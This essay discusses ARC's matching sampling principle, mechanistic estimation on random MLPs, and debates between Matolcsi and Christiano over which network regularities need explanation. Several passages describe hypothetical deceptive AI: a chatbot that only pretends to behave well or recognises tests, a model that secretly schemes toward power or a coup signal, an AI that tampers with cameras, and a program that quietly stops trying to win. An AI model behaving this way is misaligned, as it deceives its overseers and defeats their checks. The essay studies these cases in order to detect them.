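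The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a network's structure lets us do at least as well in the same time. Let *M* be the network and θ its weights. Some of the input, *c*, is the context, and the rest, *x*, varies at random. For each architecture there should be an estimator *G*, and for each θ there should be an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that

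E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)]].

The left side is the estimator's squared error and the right side is the error from sampling. *G* may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.

The context *c* prevents π from simply containing the average output. In a network that adds two numbers, for example, *c* could be the first number and *x* the second. The same π would then have to give good estimates for most first numbers, and it is too short to list every answer.

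*G* must also be "mechanistic", the one informal requirement in the principle. Roughly, this means that it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical. Suppose a network takes *n* bits, a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, and *G* runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic method should estimate 100/2ⁿ, counting 1 for each of those 100 inputs and 0 for the rest, because it has found no structural reason to expect the same output from the others. It can estimate 1 only if π explains why the output is always 1.

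The advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knows about the three failures and their independence can estimate each failure's probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total.

The compact proofs in the previous section require a guarantee, and small unstructured errors can quickly make that guarantee worthless. Estimates can instead rely on the assumption that those errors are random and largely cancel, so estimation may work on larger networks. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability.

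The basic principle, like the conjecture about circuits, doesn't specify how to find the explanation π. A second version requires an algorithm that builds π alongside training and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

### Results so far

The best results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a plain network in which each layer feeds only the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that never runs the network on an input. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. The simplest version mainly tracks each neuron's average, and more detailed versions also track correlations among two, three or four neurons.

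For a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling to an accuracy of ε takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε² if ε is small enough. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions.

On ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

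The results for rare events seem more important for safety. For networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm estimated how often a neuron would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples are almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

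The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating the share of possible settings that satisfy a random logical formula. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers outsiders prizes totaling at least $100,000 for improving on the Center's algorithms for random MLPs.

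These results accurately describe what chance alone would produce, and the no-coincidence argument depends on such a description to identify which regularities are surprising. None of the results explains a surprising regularity. A random network needs no explanation π, and the algorithm works because such a network has no special structure to miss.

### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the work to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would be to update the explanation after each step of training. The Center expects the inductive step to be much harder. In a trained network, particular combinations of many neurons can matter a great deal, and an algorithm that tracks only pairs or triples would miss them. The explanation would have to specify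 which combinations to track.

Early work shows signs of the difficulty. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold only for random networks. In 2025 the Center reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained.

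The circuit conjecture doesn't settle the matter either. A trained network is surprising because it predicts its data far better than a random network would, but the conjecture is about strings that end in zeros. One commenter suggested stating a version about transformers that predict text well, and said the Center should try to show that its abstract conjecture implies this concrete version. Nobody seems to have done this.

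Even if the principle holds for trained networks, it doesn't favour a shared structure over a patchwork. The explanation may be as long as the network's own weights, so it can list hundreds of separate rules. A "bag of heuristics" would be an acceptable explanation of accurate arithmetic. Researchers could expect to find an explanation in the weights, but they would still need swaps, removals and tests on new cases to learn whether it involves one mechanism or many. The explanation can also include facts that the network absorbed from its data, without deriving them from anything deeper.

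### Doubts about the principle itself

Some critics think that mathematics is full of facts with no short explanation. In the comments on the conjecture, one critic points to patterns that hold for an enormous range of numbers before they break, and to Kurt Gödel's result that some short true statements have only extremely long proofs. The same critic cites Stephen Wolfram's view that the behavior of many simple programs has no shorter explanation than running them. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation for why it did.

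The Center agrees about that program, but doesn't count it as an outrageous coincidence. If it takes ten bits to specify a case, there are about 1,000 cases to choose from, and something with a 1% chance should happen in about ten of them. The principle applies only when a coincidence would be very unlikely to happen in any of the available cases. This is a good reply to the examples, and the same comparison separated *n* = 10 from *n* = 20 for circuits. But it doesn't show that sufficiently unlikely coincidences always have a reason, so that is still a matter of judgement.

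Philosophers have a similar dispute about physical events. If a coin alternates between heads and tails over many tosses, some say that the pattern needs an explanation and is probably not due to chance. Dan Baras argues against this idea in *A strike against a striking principle*, and notes that others have used the idea to argue that someone designed the universe. Any particular sequence of 20 tosses has the same chance, about one in a million, so low probability can't be what makes the alternating sequence special. The circuit conjecture partly avoids that problem because it specifies the property in advance and gives a standard for what chance would produce.

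David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he calls the no-coincidence principle for mathematics dubious, though "somewhat plausibly true". He accepts that he and his colleagues could nearly always find a short heuristic argument for the famous theorems and conjectures they looked at. For example, there is a simple and convincing argument that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, although nobody has found a proof. But famous statements are a biased sample, since mathematicians tend to study statements they find natural.

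Matolcsi is more worried about writing such arguments in a formal language. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without anyone creating a formal language for them, and he thinks creating one would be revolutionary. He recalls that his colleagues usually gave their ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success, and his own estimate is much lower.

A researcher who had returned to the Center replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that its answers had become bolder and easier to refute. The Center now imagines a family of estimators that use different amounts of computation. For a network with a trillion weights, one explanation of roughly the same size should let them answer typical questions about the network, and they would compute unimportant details themselves. Anyone can compare the estimates with sampling, which makes failure easier to recognise, but the Center has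 not yet presented a trained network that passes this test.

### Explanations that people can understand

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They also propose a different kind of optimism, the principle of explanatory optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this principle is true.

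The Center doesn't need anyone to understand the explanation, because an algorithm will use it, and it doubts that people will be able to understand the structures most relevant to safety. But it wants to account for a network's whole performance, while an interpretability researcher may be satisfied with the parts that matter for some purpose. Either view could be right without the other, since every outrageous regularity might have a reason that no person could follow, or people might understand most of what matters in networks that also contain a few unexplained coincidences.

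The networks that multiply in S₅ provide mixed evidence about how much people can understand. A person can follow the best explanation of these networks, but it guaranteed high accuracy for fewer than half of them, and they are very small and were trained on a task that mathematicians already understood.

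## Where explanation may stop

GPT-2 usually continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" often followed "Barack" in its training text. The same explanation applies to "the capital of France" and "Paris", and nobody will find a deeper reason for either by searching the weights.

The example comes from Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Empirical regularities like this one worried him even more than the problem of formalising heuristic arguments. ARC thinks his posts will help readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

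It is hard to decide what else belongs in the same category. Suppose a chatbot behaves well in every test where the prompt asks it to. Someone could call this an empirical regularity too, because it comes from the training data, and stop looking for an explanation. But a chatbot that only pretended to be well behaved would give the same results. Anyone who accepts "Obama" as a brute fact therefore needs a reason to treat good behaviour differently.

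### Apples and the Moon

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts in its decisions, but it has learned nothing that connects them. An explanation of its behaviour has to mention both facts. Deriving them from gravity would make the explanation better by most standards, but it would then describe physics and not the model. Similarly, the network in the orbit study predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned Newton's laws.

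An intervention could show whether a model uses one internal variable for gravity or stores its facts about apples and the Moon separately. If it uses one variable, changing that variable would change its predictions about both. If it stores the facts separately, we could make it predict that apples float, and it would still predict that the Moon stays in orbit. Someone who explained both predictions by gravity would wrongly expect the Moon prediction to change too.

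Matolcsi was also concerned about how much computation this would take. If the search that builds the explanation during training gets credit for connecting facts, it may spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which could take arbitrarily more computation than training the model did. The search might then use up its compute budget before it reached anything relevant to deception.

### How much effort each fact deserves

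In 2025 the Center planned to limit its search for explanations to a fixed percentage of the computation used for training, and to score each fact by how important it was to explain. The search would then find the easiest and most important parts first. The Center didn't plan to draw a sharp line between facts that need an explanation and facts that don't.

The score would have to treat "Obama follows Barack" as something like an axiom. It would also have to reward the search when it breaks "the model behaves well in tests" into parts such as "the model wants power" and "seeming nice in tests helps it get power", if that was how the model worked. Matolcsi thought nobody had a good plan for building such a score and doubted that it was possible.

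One way he considered to narrow the task was to explain only the model's reasoning and ignore its beliefs about the world. But the two are probably hard to separate, and some of those beliefs matter for safety, such as the model's estimate of how likely it is to meet a signal to start a coup. The model's reasoning may also contain as many unexplained details as human psychology does, most of them unimportant.

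Another way is to explain only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi worried that this treats the model too much like a person. The Center was then studying a small network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what that network understands.

The Center also considered working backwards from a catastrophe. Suppose a weaker model that we trust can reliably judge whether an action is catastrophic, but takes too long to check every action. Researchers could treat the two models as one computation and try to explain why the weaker one rarely flags an action as catastrophic. They would then focus on whatever affects that judgment. However, nobody knew how to trace the judgment back to the relevant parts of the stronger model.

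One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves this kind of problem. A network can't store every fact like "apples fall" and "pears fall" separately, but training it to reduce its prediction errors is enough to determine which facts it compresses and which it memorises, without anyone specifying them. A search with a suitably similar score should therefore treat the same facts as basic.

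Matolcsi answered that training only has to devote capacity to what improves the model's performance. The search also has to explain scheming, where a model secretly works towards its own goals, even if the scheming doesn't affect performance, and it has to do this without spending effort on everything else that doesn't. This is a good objection to any score based on performance alone.

### Behaviour that depends on outside tools

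A model's success can depend on things that aren't in its weights. If it solves problems by running code in a Python interpreter, a full explanation of its success has to include that the interpreter works. If it searches the internet, the explanation has to include what is on the internet.

In 2025 the Center answered that the explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model has. Matolcsi couldn't see what this would explain. The model's success rate depends on the real interpreter, while its information about the interpreter seems to explain only why it would predict success.

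Deciding where explanation may stop is harder when other people or AI systems are involved. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to fill the shelves. We can expect this without knowing anything about the deliveries, and there may be no other short explanation. But suppose an AI guards a diamond that its owner can see only through cameras. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains what the owner sees equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

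### The reply from 2026

The Center's 2026 reply to Matolcsi is evidently by Paul Christiano, since its author mentions being back at the Center and Christiano announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Matolcsi had worked on Christiano's research agenda.

In 2025, he recalls, the Center imagined treating some logical facts as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This was alarming because the same reasoning could justify treating "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. The Center now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. It takes facts as given only if they concern the source of the data, such as which names follow which.

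Christiano's answer about tools follows from this division. "The calculator gives correct results" is a fact about the model's environment, so researchers can learn it from observation and add it to the explanation. The explanation then covers the model's real success rate rather than its beliefs, which seems to answer Matolcsi's question. Christiano promises less about other agents. If an AI builds a second AI to do its job, he expects both us and the first AI to be uncertain whether the second is aligned.

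In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC explains why observation is acceptable for the data but not for the model. We can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so we have to measure it. But training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised nature to do either. This argument is weaker for inputs written by people attacking the model or by other AI systems.

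Winer's simplest case is a bell curve with an unknown mean. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and a network raises an alarm whenever the measurement exceeds 3. If the true mean is 0, the network raises an alarm 0.135% of the time. Running it on 100 measurements produces no alarms 87% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. We could instead use the 100 measurements to estimate the mean and then calculate the alarm rate, which would typically be off by about a third. But this improvement depends on assuming a bell curve, and 100 measurements can't confirm that assumption so far from the mean.

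### Why good behaviour isn't a brute fact

Researchers still have to decide which facts about the data to assume, and Christiano prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up very few of the model's weights. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because its truth depends on everything the model computes. No sensible learning method would adopt it as an assumption about the data. On this view, researchers don't need a separate rule against treating good behaviour as a brute fact.

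This seems right, but we need to distinguish it from a similar statement. "The assistants in the training examples behave well when asked" is a simple fact about the data, and researchers can take it as given. It doesn't follow that the model behaves well in new situations, which depends on what the model computes and so still needs an explanation.

The preference for simple facts helps less with apples and the Moon, because one law of gravity is arguably simpler than two separate facts. Christiano also wants to assume roughly the same facts the model has learned. He expects to find them by learning everything about the environment needed to predict the model's loss, which measures its errors in training. He says this should capture at least what the model could have learned, so it may capture more. But the extra knowledge should do little harm if researchers keep their description of the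 world separate from their analysis of the network. They can then describe the world with one law of gravity and still find that the network stores two unconnected facts.

Christiano also thinks the Center no longer has to decide how much effort each feature of the computation deserves, because the estimator can work out unstructured details itself. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. He agrees that deciding how much effort to allocate is still a problem for facts about the data.

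One commenter suggested replacing real data with inputs from a second network that turns random numbers into realistic text, so that everything would be computation. But the second network would have learned from real data, so someone would still have to explain its brute facts. Another of the Center's researchers at first hoped to postpone the question, but came to agree with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid it.

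Winer says the Center has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail to Christiano's update.

### Testing the reply on chess

A chess program that learns only by playing against itself is a good test because it has no outside data. AlphaZero, which Winer discusses, learned board games this way. If the 2026 reply is right, nothing about such a program is a brute fact, not even the value it assigns to a queen.

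Christiano's example is a chess program that is 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent if it loses its queen. If it would otherwise win half its games, it now wins 1.9% of them. Playing 1,000 games gives an estimate of this figure with a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. The Center should be able to estimate it more accurately with the same amount of computation, using only the rules and the two programs' weights. If the Center fails, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the queen's value an empirical regularity.

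The answer would be different for a program that learned by imitating human games. In its data, people who lose their queen would usually lose the game. The program might value its queen highly for that reason alone, without having learned anything about how the queen's moves help it win.

A good explanation should also reveal when the program isn't trying to win a game. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the estimator would never report this in words but would give a lower chance of winning in those games, because trying is part of what makes winning likely. The same should apply to its estimate of the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong.

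Nobody has carried out this test. Christiano expects a chess program to be as hard to explain as a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs. He says the Center can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He thinks all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that people can find them without much more difficulty than they had finding the phenomena.

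AlphaZero also shows that an explanation can be complete without being useful. A short program and a random seed determine all its weights, but running that program means repeating the training. Winer suggests adding longer programs that run faster, and admits that these ideas are half-baked.

### Testing the reply on a random function

Suppose someone tosses a coin to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of 1,024 inputs, and a network learns the whole table. The only explanation for why the network answers 1 to input 417 is that the table has a 1 there. In Christiano's terms, this is a brute fact about the data with no shorter explanation. Fewer than one in 1,000 such tables have a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

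An explanation still needs to show how the network recognises input 417 and retrieves the right entry, perhaps from many different wordings of the question. It can take the table as given.

A computation can also contain a random table, even when no data is involved. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit with 100 input bits that depends only on the first ten and happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. An explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not a reason for the 49%. That figure is about 10 settings short of half, and 1,024 coin tosses would typically miss half by about 16. An estimator can run the circuit on each setting instead. "Explain everything" therefore can't mean finding a reason for every number, and a direct calculation is enough for chance details like this one.

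The harder case is a table that only looks random. Suppose a short secret key generated all 1,024 entries, but the network memorised them without finding the key. The table is then the right description of what the network learned, even though the key is the simplest description of the data. Testing the network's outputs can show whether it found the key if some entries were left out of training. A network that had found the key would get those entries right, while one that had only memorised the others would do no better than chance.

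### Depth and coincidence

In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward argue that one generalisation explains more deeply than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions. For example, Galileo's rule that an object falls about 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds holds for heavy and light objects, if we ignore air resistance. It would fail if someone changed the Earth's mass, but Newton's law would still hold and give the new distance.

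To apply this to a network, we have to intervene on the network rather than on the things it models. Newton's law is deeper than two separate facts about apples and the Moon because it still predicts how they move when we change the Earth's mass. But if a network stores the two facts separately, the law gives wrong predictions about what the network will do when we change its activations.

The same idea helps with "Barack". GPT-2 usually continues a familiar name with whatever followed it in training. This more general rule should still hold if someone replaced "Obama" with another surname throughout the training text and retrained the network. The rule is deeper, but it isn't specific to Obama. We can therefore keep looking for the mechanism that recalls names even after we stop looking for a reason why GPT-2 recalls this particular surname.

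Work on coincidence deals with cases where every part has an explanation but the whole doesn't. In *Causes and Coincidences* (1992), David Owens argues that the parts of a coincidence have independent causes. If two friends meet by chance at a station, one may be there for work and the other to visit an aunt. These reasons explain why each came, and there is nothing more to find out about why they came at the same time.

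Mathematics has apparent coincidences too. Marc Lange discusses one in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences (and Why Does It Matter)?* (2010). Take any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keys from 1 to 9, and read it forwards and then backwards. This gives sixteen numbers, such as 123321 and 159951, and 37 divides them all. We can prove this with sixteen separate divisions, but it still looks like a coincidence. A single formula removes that impression. The three digits are always equally spaced, so we can write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, and the number is

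1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), where 1221 = 33 × 37.

The formula also covers 246642, which isn't one of the sixteen but is divisible by 37. The sixteen divisions give us no reason to expect that.

A patchwork that adds correctly is like the sixteen divisions. Each piece has its own mechanism, so nothing in the weights explains why they all agree, but training shaped every piece with the same correct sums. A researcher who finds no shared mechanism can still explain the regularity by this training history. That explanation helps predict what retraining on different data would do. It is much less useful for predicting what happens when someone disables one piece, or how the network will handle sums unlike those in its training data.

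### Questions to ask of a confirmed regularity

1. **Can we state it without mentioning the model?** "Paris is the capital of France" is a fact about the world, and researchers can take it as given. "This chatbot refuses dangerous requests" is a fact about the model, so it needs an explanation.
2. **Would different data have changed it?** Researchers can train a small copy on altered text, for instance with a different surname after "Barack". If the answer changes with the text, they should study how the network recalls such facts and stop asking why it recalls this one.
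3. **Do the cases change together?** If changing the model's prediction about apples leaves its prediction about the Moon alone, a single explanation for both probably describes the world and not the model.
4. **What else does the explanation predict?** A proposed mechanism should predict the results of interventions that played no part in finding the regularity. If it only restates the cases already tested, it adds no depth.
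5. **What does it depend on outside the model?** The experimenter can replace the calculator with one that rounds its results, or give the model a less competent assistant. If the regularity disappears, part of its explanation lies in the tool or the assistant.
6. **What would we miss by stopping here?** It rarely matters if nobody finds a deeper reason why a model answers "Paris". If a model behaves well in tests, the missing reason could be that it recognises the tests, so this regularity deserves more effort even if the first five questions suggest nothing unusual.
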